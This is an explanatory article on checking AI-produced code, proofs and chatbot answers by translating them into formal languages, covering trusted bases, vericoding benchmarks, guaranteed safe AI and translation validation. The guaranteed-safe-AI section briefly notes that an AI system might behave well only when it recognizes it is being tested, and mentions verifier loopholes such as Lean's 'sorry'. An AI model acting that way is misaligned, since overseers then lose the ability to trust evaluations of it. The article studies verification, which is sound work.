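# Verifying AI outputs by translating them into another language, and the bugs this misses

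## How an output is checked by translating it

Formal verification means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a program, a design or a mathematical argument has some stated property. A test shows what a program does on the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C meet their specification for every input, but Tolmach and Klaus (2026) recall in *The proof is in the spec* that this first required years of expert work on the specification.

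AI models have made computer-checked proofs easier to produce. In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. No mathematician has to read it all, because a comparatively small program can check it and reject any step that does not follow. The check is the same whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so the method appeals to people who must rely on the work of an AI model they do not trust.

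The checker handles only formal languages, though. The artifact (the program, proof, plan or claim that the AI model produced) is often written in Python, C or English, so somebody has to translate it first, and the result of the check applies to that translation.

### From intent to running program

The procedure starts with intent, which is what the people who asked for the artifact wanted. Somebody writes the intent down as a specification, a formal statement of what the artifact must do. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) divides a specification into the properties the system must have and the assumptions about its environment, such as the network and the file system. Next, a person or a machine translates the artifact into a formal model, a version of it in a language that a proof tool can handle. A person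 or, increasingly, an AI model then supplies a proof that the formal model meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof. If the artifact is a program, a compiler turns it into machine code and a computer runs it.

Write *I* for the intent, *S* for the specification, *M* for the formal model and *P* for the program that finally runs. People want to conclude that *P* does what *I* asks. The checker certifies that *M* satisfies *S*, and neither *P* nor *I* occurs in that theorem. To get from one claim to the other, all of the following must hold:

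- The specification is faithful: whatever satisfies *S* would also satisfy the people who asked.
- The translation is faithful: every behavior of the artifact is also a behavior of the formal model (the technical name for this relation is refinement). If the translator left out an error path, the proof does not cover that path.
- The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts no proof of a false statement.
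- The compiler preserves the meaning of the program, and so does everything underneath it: libraries, operating system, hardware.
- The assumptions about the surroundings are true in the place where the program runs.

When one of these fails, the theorem can still be true while the program misbehaves. An AI model can now write the formal model, the specification and the proof in one go. Tolmach and Klaus warn that if nobody reviews the formal model and the specification, both "can go quietly wrong", since the checker examines only the proof. Keles (2026) likewise argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a proof needs no outside review, but the definitions, the formal model and the prover do. He would like people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which thing were verified.

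### Proof assistants, solvers and the trusted base

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), in which people or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs. Much of its code is for convenience, such as parsing notation, filling in details the user left out, and running tactics, which are small programs that search for the next steps of a proof. A small core called the kernel makes the final check of each finished proof, in its own minimal language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that nobody needs to trust even complicated tactics, because whatever they find must still pass the kernel as an explicit proof. Lean's kernel is small enough that outsiders can write their own version and use it to check the same proof again.

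An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver works without a human-written proof. It takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays and similar data and tries to determine whether any values make it true. To show that *x* > 3 implies *x* > 2, one gives the solver the negation, "*x* > 3 and *x* ≤ 2". If no value satisfies it, the implication holds. The verifier for the programming language Dafny uses this method. It uses a tool called Boogie to turn a program and its specification into many such formulas, then passes them to a solver called Z3. Usually no small kernel rechecks the answer, so Dafny users depend on all of Boogie and Z3 being correct.

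That dependence is part of the trusted base, which is everything unproved that must be correct for the result to mean what people take it to mean. For a verified system, Fonseca and colleagues include the specification, the verifier, the compiler, the build system, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware. The proof is not included because the checker has already checked it.

### Three directions of translation

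Lifting translates existing code from an ordinary programming language into the language of a proof tool. An AI model can do this by reading TypeScript and writing Lean, but the result, as Tolmach and Klaus put it, is the AI model's interpretation of the code. The model may have dropped an error path, or assumed that a function never calls back into its caller. They prefer a mechanical translator that follows a formal definition of the source language. Such a translator can have bugs too, but fixing a faulty rule fixes every translation that used it. One can also prove the translator correct, construct by construct, as the makers of the C compiler CompCert did.

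Machine code can also be lifted. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program. Lifting machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base, because any mistake the compiler made is in the code under study. A single formal model of the processor also works for programs written in many languages. But that model has to be correct, as does the model of how Linux runs a process, and Keles considers the remaining trusted surface "still huge".

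Compiling out goes the other way. A programmer writes a program in the proof tool's own language, proves things about it, and then has a compiler turn it into something that runs. The developers of Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems, wrote and proved their code in Coq, had Coq translate it into OCaml, and ran the OCaml. The proof is about the text the programmer wrote, so there is nothing to lift, but the compiler is back in the trusted base. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, anyone who wants a theorem to hold for the executable, and not just for the program as written in Lean, must also trust the Lean compiler (which produces C), the C compiler, and any hand-written replacements that programmers have substituted for Lean functions to make them faster.

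The remaining direction is from ordinary language into logic, which is called autoformalization when a machine does it. Fermat's Last Theorem is relatively easy to translate: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. The statement is one line long, every word in it has an agreed mathematical meaning, and a reader can compare the English with the Lean version. "The program handles user data safely" is much harder to translate. C has a standard, so people can write a formal semantics for it and prove a translator correct against that. English has no such definition, so the final check is for a person to read the formal statement and judge whether it matches what they meant.

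A single job can involve all three translations. If someone asks an AI model in English for a verified addition to an existing program, the request has to be translated into logic, the existing code into the prover's language, and the new code back out of it.

### Binary search, from specification to crash

Binary search finds a value *t* in a sorted list *a* of *n* elements by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain *t*, and repeating. The intent is simple enough: find where *t* is, or where it would go. In outline the program is:

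```
lo = 0
hi = n
while lo < hi:
    mid = (lo + hi) / 2      # rounded down
    if a[mid] < t:
        lo = mid + 1
    else:
        hi = mid
return lo
```

The specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition is what must be true when the program starts, in this case that the list is sorted. The postcondition is what the program guarantees when it ends, in this case that every element before the returned position is smaller than *t* and every element from that position on is at least *t*. The caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, and the proof does not cover unsorted lists.

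The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the first pass and again after every pass. One that works is that 0 ≤ *lo* ≤ *hi* ≤ *n*, everything to the left of *lo* is smaller than *t*, and everything from *hi* on is at least *t*. Both regions are empty at the start, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds at the top of a pass, where *lo* < *hi*. Then 2·*lo* ≤ *lo* + *hi* < 2·*hi*, and halving and rounding down gives *lo* ≤ *mid* < *hi*, so *mid* is a real position in the list. If the element there is smaller than *t*, then so is everything before it, because the list is sorted, and setting *lo* to *mid* + 1 preserves the invariant. Otherwise everything from *mid* on is at least *t*, and setting *hi* to *mid* preserves it. The gap between *lo* and *hi* shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end. When it does, *lo* equals *hi*, and the invariant implies the postcondition.

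This proof has no mistake. Viper Project's *Binary Search* develops much the same argument in Gobra, a verifier for the Go language, and Gobra accepts the program for small arrays.

In the formal model here, *lo*, *hi* and *mid* are mathematical integers, which have no upper limit. A Java `int` has 32 bits and a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. Suppose the program is searching the part of a very long list between *lo* = 1,500,000,000 and *hi* = 2,000,000,000. The sum should be 3,500,000,000, which does not fit. The machine keeps the lowest 32 bits, which here means subtracting 2³² = 4,294,967,296, and gets −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, but the true midpoint is 1,750,000,000. Java stops with an error when the program tries to read the element at a negative position. In C, the consequences are unpredictable.

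Java's standard library contained this bug for about nine years. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes how it came to light in code Bloch had written, after it broke somebody's program. Only a list of about a billion elements triggers the bug, and few people had one in the 1990s. Bloch had learned binary search from Jon Bentley, whose book *Programming Pearls* contains the same program, along with tests and Bentley's careful but informal proof on paper. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Bentley's 1983 remark that the proof was "still unfinished by some standards", because it left open runtime errors such as word overflow.

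The translation failed. The theorem is about addition on the integers, where *lo* ≤ (*lo* + *hi*) / 2 holds for every *lo* ≤ *hi*, so the crash is not a counterexample to it. In Java, the plus sign means addition that wraps around at 32 bits, and for that operation the step from 2·*lo* ≤ *lo* + *hi* to *lo* ≤ *mid* fails. In *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025), Hillel Wayne instead classifies the bug as a proof of the wrong property, though he says it could equally well be described as a false assumption that integers cannot overflow. The classification matters mostly for the repair. If the formal model uses 32-bit arithmetic, the proof fails and exposes the bug. If the integers stay unbounded and the specification adds the precondition *n* ≤ 2³⁰, the sum always fits and the proof also holds on the machine, provided every caller respects the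 limit.

Some verification tools let the user choose whether to check for integer overflow. Gobra does not check for it by default, according to Viper Project's *Overflow Checking*. When the option is on and the array is huge, Gobra rejects the line that computes the midpoint in binary search. Dasdan (2026), in *Binary Search Variants*, planted six bugs in Dafny versions of the algorithm, and the verifier caught all six. Five violated ordinary requirements: that indices stay in range, that loops end, and that postconditions hold. The verifier caught the sixth, an overflow, only because Dasdan had added a line requiring *lo* + *hi* to be at most 2,147,483,647. Dafny's `int` type is unbounded, so the verifier would have had nothing to reject without that line, and an author who has not thought of overflow will not write it.

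Python's standard library still computes the midpoint as (*lo* + *hi*) / 2, as Dasdan points out. This is correct because Python's integers are unbounded too, but porting the line to Java, C or Rust with fixed-width integers brings the bug back.

The usual fix is *lo* + (*hi* − *lo*) / 2. In the example this is 1,500,000,000 + 250,000,000, and no intermediate value exceeds the limit. For C, Bloch first proposed a different formula that still added the two signed numbers and then reinterpreted the wrapped result. He corrected it in 2008 after Antoine Trux, an engineer at Nokia, pointed out that under the C standard the result is undefined when the sum of two signed numbers overflows, so it is not guaranteed to wrap.

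## Proposals to verify AI outputs by translation

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that customers can reasonably demand a proof with every piece of AI-written code, now that AI models can write both programs and proofs. Kleppmann would rather have an AI model prove its code correct than have people review it, and he would prefer code with such a proof to handwritten code. If the model invents nonsense while searching for a proof, no harm is done, because the proof checker rejects the attempt and the model has to try again.

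Advocates' best argument is that checking a proof takes little effort, an accepted proof covers every input, and nobody has to trust the author. Kleppmann adds that the checker is a small, verified program, so getting an invalid proof past it is virtually impossible. That description fits Lean better than Dafny, whose users have to trust all of Boogie and Z3. Advocates also assume a correct specification, and their proposals differ considerably in who writes it.

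### Code that arrives with a proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines vericoding as writing a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. It contrasts this with vibe coding, in which an AI model works from an informal description, without any proof. In each benchmark task, the AI model receives a specification in Dafny, Lean or Verus (a verifier for Rust) and fills in the program and the proof. One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers, represented as lists of 0s and 1s. The precondition is that both lists contain only 0s and 1s. The postcondition is that the result is also such a list, and that its value equals the sum of the two input values. Anyone who accepts this specification can rely on the proven function without reading its code.

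The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed compilation and quality checks. The team took them from older verification benchmarks, collections of programming exercises, and the documentation of libraries such as NumPy. AI models wrote formal specifications from English descriptions where none existed, and translated existing ones between formal languages. An AI model also compared the translations with their sources, partly to catch postconditions that had become just "true", which every program satisfies.

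A solution has to pass two checks. A script looks for known ways around the verifier, such as Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, and then the verifier itself runs. After a failure the AI model sees the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts for most tasks. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine AI models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language:

| Language | Best single AI model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
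|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

People usually quote the figures in the right-hand column, which no single AI model achieved. The table also leaves out about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, of which the nine models together solved 41.8%.

Dafny probably leads partly because it requires less to be proved. Its integers are unbounded, like those in the binary search proof, while Verus proofs must handle Rust's machine integers and rule out overflow. Some of Dafny's extra successes may therefore come from proofs that cover less of what happens on a real machine. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that Lean's results are due to the training data, which contained more mathematics than program verification.

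They also read a random sample of successful solutions, five for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in about a quarter of the successes, the AI model had proved something other than what the task's authors intended, usually not because of an error by the model.

These rates date from September 2025 and almost certainly understate what current AI models can do, since performance was already rising quickly then. On DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs that lack only the annotations the verifier needs, the best AI model solved 68% in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% a little over a year later. But the vericoding tasks are small, typically solvable in under 100 lines of code, so even a perfect score would not show that the method works for large programs.

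### Existing code, lifted and proved

Hardly any of the software people already depend on has a formal specification. When Anthropic and the company Theorem set out to verify 123 open-source libraries, they used the libraries' fuzz tests instead. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds generated data into a library and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on a large scale. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, software converted the existing tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that the program does not crash on any input of up to 64 MB.

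The team translated machine code compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, into Rocq. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs, each of which must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

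Taking the specification from a test saves the work of writing down what the library should do, but the resulting theorem is modest. A decompression library that returned the wrong bytes would still satisfy it unless the test checked those bytes. In one case the team proved a stronger result, that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof in Verus that it matches the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET.

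The proofs do not cover threads, dynamic linking (loading shared libraries when the program starts) or misbehaving hardware. Because the project lifted machine code, each proof also applies to only one compiled program, and the same source code compiled for a laptop has no proof. Leip quotes Anthropic's own observation that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, the usual C library on Linux, whereas the project used RISC-V and musl, a simpler C library. The compiled code can differ a lot between these setups. The function that compares two strings has 14 instructions and four branches in musl on RISC-V, while the glibc version that Leip had to handle on x86 has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

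Leip's own theorem about a complete x86 process also holds only if the processor matches the one in the developers' virtual machine and the operating system does not refuse requests for memory. Even then, the theorem allows the process to crash or get stuck before it reaches the main program.

Some properties are too important to leave to existing tests. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the code that implements the Signal messaging protocol, as compiled for 64-bit ARM processors. They proved forward secrecy, among other properties, meaning that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read yesterday's messages. A crash test cannot express this property, so people guided an AI agent in writing the specifications, and Lean's kernel checked every proof against the approved specifications. About 6.5 million lines of proof rest on 26,000 lines of specifications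 and processor semantics that somebody has to trust. Nobody has to read the other 99.6%, but 26,000 lines is still about three times the length of the C code in seL4.

Lifting is also useful for finding bugs, even when no one needs a guarantee that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software packages in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. An unfaithful translation does little harm here, because a developer can check each suspected bug against the real code. But if the search finds no bugs, the developer can't confirm this way that the code is correct.

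### English answers turned into logic

Companies also want to check what a chatbot tells their customers or staff. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. The customer supplies rules from its own documents, and the service represents them as a policy, made up of variables and logical rules. The examples in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* include `isFullTime`, which is true or false, and `tenureMonths`, a whole number. Suppose a company grants parental leave only to full-time staff who have worked there for at least a year. With one more variable, the rule is:

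```
eligible → isFullTime and tenureMonths ≥ 12
```

A chatbot tells a full-time employee who has worked at the company for eight months that she can take the leave. The service translates this exchange into `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 8` and `eligible = true`. These values contradict the rule, so the check fails, and the company can send the answer back for correction.

The logical step is exact, but translating the text into logic requires judgment. If the employee wrote that she started "last spring", the system has to convert that into a number of months. If the company counts only the months after probation, 8 may be the wrong number even though she has been there for eight months. AWS says the descriptions that customers write for their variables are the most important factor in translation accuracy. A passing check means that the answer, as translated, agrees with the policy.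 The policy may still misstate the company's documents, and the employee may have misstated her situation.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". A later announcement, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits this figure to unambiguous translations from English into logic. This excludes many of the cases where the method would be expected to struggle, so a company whose users write vaguely should not count on 99% overall. The figure also measures how well the checks recognize correct answers, not how well they catch wrong ones, which is presumably what most customers want.

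AWS has since automated part of repairing a policy. When a customer's tests fail, the software proposes changes to the logic, and the customer approves each one before it takes effect. The people who know the rules therefore make the final decision on the specification, though they may not be used to reading logic.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for guaranteeing what an AI system does in the world, as well as what its code does. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. For example, an AI model might propose a plan for running a power grid, and the control equipment would carry it out only if the verifier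 certified it.

The certificate does not have to promise perfect safety. It can be an upper bound on risk:

P(*harm* | *plan*, *W*) ≤ *ε*

Here *W* is the world model, *harm* means any violation of the safety specification, and *ε* is the highest probability of harm that people are willing to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. They admit that it is hard to formally define "harm" and what it means to cause it, and they suggest using several specifications at once where no single one is adequate.

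They argue against relying on tests because a test can find a failure but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave well only then. A self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely may become less safe if other drivers start to treat it more aggressively. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

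The precedent supports theory over trial and error, but bridge engineers have checked their models of steel and loads against many real bridges. Nobody has a comparable record for models of how a capable AI system affects a hospital or an economy.

### The dispute over world models

The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a world model that covers every potential effect relevant to the specification. Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for building one. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be hard for software to obtain. Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that working engineers have understood for decades.

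Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says some proposals would in effect require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of human DNA does, and a model detailed enough for a proof would also have to include quantum chemistry.

A world model is also a translation, but of the physical world, which has no specification like the C standard. Scientists can test the model against observations, sometimes very well, but they cannot prove it correct. The guarantee is therefore only as good as those tests, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider that kind of evidence insufficient on its own.

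They answer that the world model does not have to be exact. It can include outcomes that could not happen, as long as it leaves out none that could. It can also be a set of competing models, with the verifier approving only plans that are safe under all of them. Advocates who replied to Dickson directly accepted most of his specific points but drew a different conclusion. They agreed that how rarely industry uses formal methods is some evidence of difficulty. But they expect the next decade to be unusual, because defenders will face much more powerful adversaries and AI systems will be much better at mathematics.

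The prediction about mathematics has held up well, as the Fermat and Signal proofs show. However, those successes were in proving, and Dickson's objection is mostly about modeling. A better prover can derive more from a world model, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

The design's usefulness then depends on whether a world model cautious enough to trust would still let the verifier approve useful plans. For a robot arm behind a fence, the model may need only a generous upper limit on the arm's reach and speed. For a new drug, a model that allowed for every unknown effect would have to include fatal ones, so the verifier would reject every plan to give the drug to anyone. The design therefore looks most promising for engineered systems with few ways to affect their surroundings, and least promising for the open-ended work that people increasingly give to AI models.

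### Proofs about ordinary software

Quinn Dougherty, who co-wrote the vericoding benchmark, and others take a middle position. They want proofs about ordinary software, not about the physical world or the neural network. Nobody has to trust the AI model that writes the software.

Others do want proofs about what a network has learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of both the benchmark and the guaranteed safe AI paper, describes a tool that works out the method a small network learned for adding numbers and writes it as a Python program. His team then proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and the proof covers the Python translation rather than the network itself. He still considers the approach promising enough to argue that the law should forbid artificial general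 intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

The argument for starting with ordinary software is that the benefits come sooner. AI models are making it easier to find and exploit bugs, and a proof can rule out whole classes of them. As a lower-risk investment, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends using existing or emerging AI tools to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. It also calls for concrete plans to get people to adopt the verified versions, since the proof doesn't protect those who keep running the old code. In parallel, it recommends other defenses that work for larger programs and arrive on a more predictable schedule.

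Hatfield-Dodds has doubts about world models but broadly supports using AI to build verified software. He does not accept this as a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks developers who built only tools for verified software, and no generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. Verified software gives an attacker, human or AI, fewer ways to break in. But an AI model with permission to send email can send a harmful message without breaking in, and even a fully verified mail server would deliver it.

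## Translation validation: checking each translation separately

Nearly every proposal in the previous section relies on at least one translation that nobody has proved correct. Compiler writers have had this problem for decades. One of their answers is translation validation, which checks after each run that the output matches the input, without proving the translator itself correct. The check needs an exact definition of "matches".

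### Refinement and the direction in which proofs travel

A behavior of a program is a record of one possible run: the inputs the program received, what it sent out, and the value it returned. A run that never ends counts as a behavior too, since otherwise a program that always hangs would pass any comparison. Write Beh(*A*) for the set of all behaviors of program *A*. Program *B* refines program *A* if every behavior of *B* is also a behavior of *A*:

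Beh(*B*) ⊆ Beh(*A*)

*A* can have several behaviors for the same input because its author left a choice open. For example, a specification may allow any shortest route between two cities. A program that always returns whichever shortest route has the fewest turns refines this specification, because it returns only routes that the specification allows.

Let *Q* be the set of behaviors that satisfy some requirement, such as never reading outside an array. *A* meets the requirement if Beh(*A*) ⊆ *Q*. If *B* refines *A*, then Beh(*B*) ⊆ Beh(*A*) ⊆ *Q*, so *B* meets it too. Any property that holds for all of *A*'s behaviors therefore holds for all of *B*'s, and a proof about a formal model *M* applies to the program *P* only if *P* refines *M*.

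If *M* refines *P* instead, a property proved of *M* may not hold for *P*. Suppose whoever wrote *M* left out what *P* does when the disk is full. Every behavior of *M* is then a behavior of *P*, but even a correct proof that *M* never loses data doesn't cover the runs of *P* in which the disk fills up.

The original seL4 proof established refinement, meaning that the specification allows every behavior of the kernel's C code under a formal semantics of C. microkerneldude's *Closing the gap* (2013), a blog post from the project, explains this result and adds that it did not by itself establish that the kernel was secure.

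Some properties do not pass from *A* to *B*. If *A* is a lottery program that may draw any ticket, a program that always draws ticket 7 refines it. Secrecy can be lost in the same way. Suppose *A* receives a secret bit and may print either 0 or 1, whatever the secret is, while *B* always prints the secret. *A* allows both outputs, so *B* refines *A* even though it gives the secret away. Refinement misses the leak because it applies to each run separately, and the leak shows only when one compares runs with different secrets.

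A secrecy proof does carry over if *A* allows exactly one output for each public input, because *B* then has to produce that output. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein list noninterference (one user's secrets have no effect on what another user can observe) among the properties that their work carries down to seL4's machine code. This is right only if the version of noninterference they rely on leaves the kernel no choices that a user could observe.

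Timing fails to carry over for a simpler reason. The records do not include how long a run took. A function that compares passwords and stops at the first wrong character has the same inputs and outputs as one that always compares every character, so each refines the other. But an attacker who can time the first function can guess a password one character at a time.

### One proof for all translations, or one check for each

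CompCert's developers proved once that, for every source program *A* their compiler *T* accepts, *T*(*A*) refines *A*. A translation validator instead receives one pair of programs, *A* and *B*, and tries to prove that *B* refines *A*.

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced translation validation in 1998, and Necula applied it to a C compiler in 2000. According to the slides for NICTA's 2013 talk *Translation Validation for seL4*, Pnueli and colleagues wanted compiler correctness proofs that were easier to maintain, and Necula wanted practical support for compiler quality.

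A proof about a compiler may need updating whenever the compiler changes. LLVM, the framework behind widely used compilers for C, Rust and Swift, has about 2.6 million lines of C++ and changes constantly. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) calls it impractical to prove all of that code correct. A validator does not depend on how the translator works, so it can even check translations by an AI model. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) notes that such a model does not follow an algorithm that anyone could verify in advance.

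The drawback is that the validator has to run on every translation and may give no answer on a correct one. People also have to trust the validator unless they prove it correct. CompCert's developers proved validators correct for some stages of their compiler, so the two approaches can be combined.

### Checking a loop step by step

Suppose a program adds up *n* numbers of four bytes each, stored from address *a* onward. The source computes each number's address from an index *i*. Compilers often replace the index with an address *p* that moves forward four bytes at a time, which saves a multiplication:

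```
source                          target
i = 0;  s = 0                   p = a;  e = a + 4*n;  r = 0
while i < n:                    while p != e:
    s = s + load(a + 4*i)           r = r + load(p)
    i = i + 1                       p = p + 4
return s                        return r
```

The validator first pairs points in the two programs, here the tops of the two loops. Then it guesses a relation between the two states that should hold whenever both programs are at those points. A good guess is that *s* = *r*, *p* = *a* + 4*i*, and *i* ≤ *n*.

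Next it generates the conditions under which the guess is right:

- The relation holds on first arrival. At that point *i* is 0, *p* is *a*, and both sums are 0.
- Both loops make the same decision. Since *p* = *a* + 4*i* and *e* = *a* + 4*n*, the two addresses are equal exactly when *i* = *n*, provided the array fits in memory.
- One pass through both loops preserves the relation. Both programs load from the same address, so the sums stay equal, and *p* + 4 = *a* + 4(*i* + 1).

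Finally, the validator negates each condition and sends it to an SMT solver. If the solver confirms every condition, then by induction the relation holds on every pass. Both loops therefore stop after the same number of passes and return the same sum.

Without *i* ≤ *n* in the relation, the second condition would fail, because the solver could return *i* = *n* + 1 as a counterexample, where the source loop stops and the target loop keeps going. No real run reaches that state, but the weaker relation allows it, so the validator would have to guess another relation.

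A bad guess makes the conditions fail, so it only wastes time. The guesses can therefore come from rules of thumb or, as in the most recent work, from an AI model. Pnueli and colleagues already recommended separating the search for a proof from the program that checks it.

### Replacing *x* + 1 > *x* by "true"

C compilers may replace the comparison `x + 1 > x`, where `x` is a 32-bit signed integer, with the constant "true". For every `x` below 2,147,483,647, the sum fits and both versions give "true". At `x` = 2,147,483,647, the sum overflows. This is undefined behavior, which means the C standard sets no requirements on what the program then does.

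The definition of refinement allows this if a program with undefined behavior on some input is treated as having every possible behavior on that input. At *x* = 2,147,483,647, the source may return "true", return "false" or crash. The target returns "true", which is one of these behaviors, so the target refines the source.

The two are still not equivalent. On an ordinary processor the sum wraps around to −2,147,483,648, and the comparison gives "false". An unoptimized build of the program can therefore return "false" where the optimized build returns "true". Refinement does not hold in reverse. A compiler may not replace "true" with `x + 1 > x`, because that would add behaviors. Programmers who wrote the comparison to detect overflow may find that the compiler has removed their check, which the C standard allows. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that they check refinement because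 compilers often change the meaning of code in ways the language allows.

Whether the rewrite is valid depends on which language definition the validator uses. To check the rewrite, the validator uses the solver to search for an *x* other than 2,147,483,647 with *x* + 1 ≤ *x*, and none exists. In Java, however, the sum wraps by definition, so the search includes 2,147,483,647 and the solver returns it as a counterexample.

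### The machine code of seL4

The original seL4 proof ended at the C code, which left the compiler in the trusted base. Sewell and colleagues cite a testing study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers.

The seL4 team tried compiling the kernel with CompCert but were not satisfied. CompCert's proof uses one formal reading of the C standard, written in Coq, and the seL4 proof uses another, written in Isabelle. Operating systems sometimes break the standard on purpose to control the hardware, and the two readings might differ there. So the team went back to an ordinary compiler, gcc 4.5.1, and validated its output in 2013.

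By then the kernel had about 9,500 lines of C, which compiled to 11,736 ARM instructions. The team converted the C code, exactly as the Isabelle proof reads it, into a graph of simple operations. A decompiler turned the machine code into mathematical functions and proved that each function describes its instructions correctly, according to a formal model of ARM processors. Myreen and another researcher, Fox, had tested that model extensively against real chips. The validator then compared the two results function by function, using two SMT solvers.

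One of the paper's small examples is a C function that averages two unsigned numbers by computing `(i + j) / 2`. The compiler produces three instructions: add, shift right by one bit, and return. The decompiler extracts a function that adds two 32-bit numbers with wraparound and then halves the sum. Unsigned numbers also wrap in C, so the source and the compiled code return the same result for every input. Given 4,000,000,000 and 4,000,000,000, both return an average of 1,852,516,352 because the sum wraps. A correct translation preserves this bug, which is the same as the midpoint bug in binary search.

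The team proved refinement for every function that the earlier proof covered when gcc compiled the kernel at optimization level 1. The kernel normally uses level 2, and staying at level 1 makes system calls 15–20% slower. At level 2, the team could extract functions from 98% of the code and prove refinement for the vast majority of the extracted functions that contain no loops. Like the earlier proof, this work leaves out the kernel's assembly routines and the C code that accesses hardware directly.

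The result removed gcc and the program that reads C into Isabelle from the trusted base. It added the ARM model and the validation tool, including the SMT solvers and a conversion step that nobody had proved correct. A follow-up, *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014), aimed to repeat the result with the most dependable tools available, because the first version had been tailored to certain highly optimized solvers. Sewell later extended the approach in a doctoral thesis, which treats timing separately from correctness.

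### Alive2 and the meaning of LLVM code

LLVM's optimizers work on LLVM IR, an intermediate language between the source language and machine code. Alive2 compares one function before and after an optimization, using the solver Z3 to look for an input on which refinement fails.

LLVM IR has two grades of undefined behavior. The immediate kind, such as division by zero, permits anything. The milder kind produces a marker value called poison, which spreads through later calculations and becomes immediate undefined behavior only if the program uses it for something like deciding which way to branch. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, spell out what refinement then requires for each input:

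- If the source triggers immediate undefined behavior, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return any value or poison, but must not trigger immediate undefined behavior.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's test suite and found 47 new bugs. LLVM's developers had fixed 28 of them by the time the paper came out.

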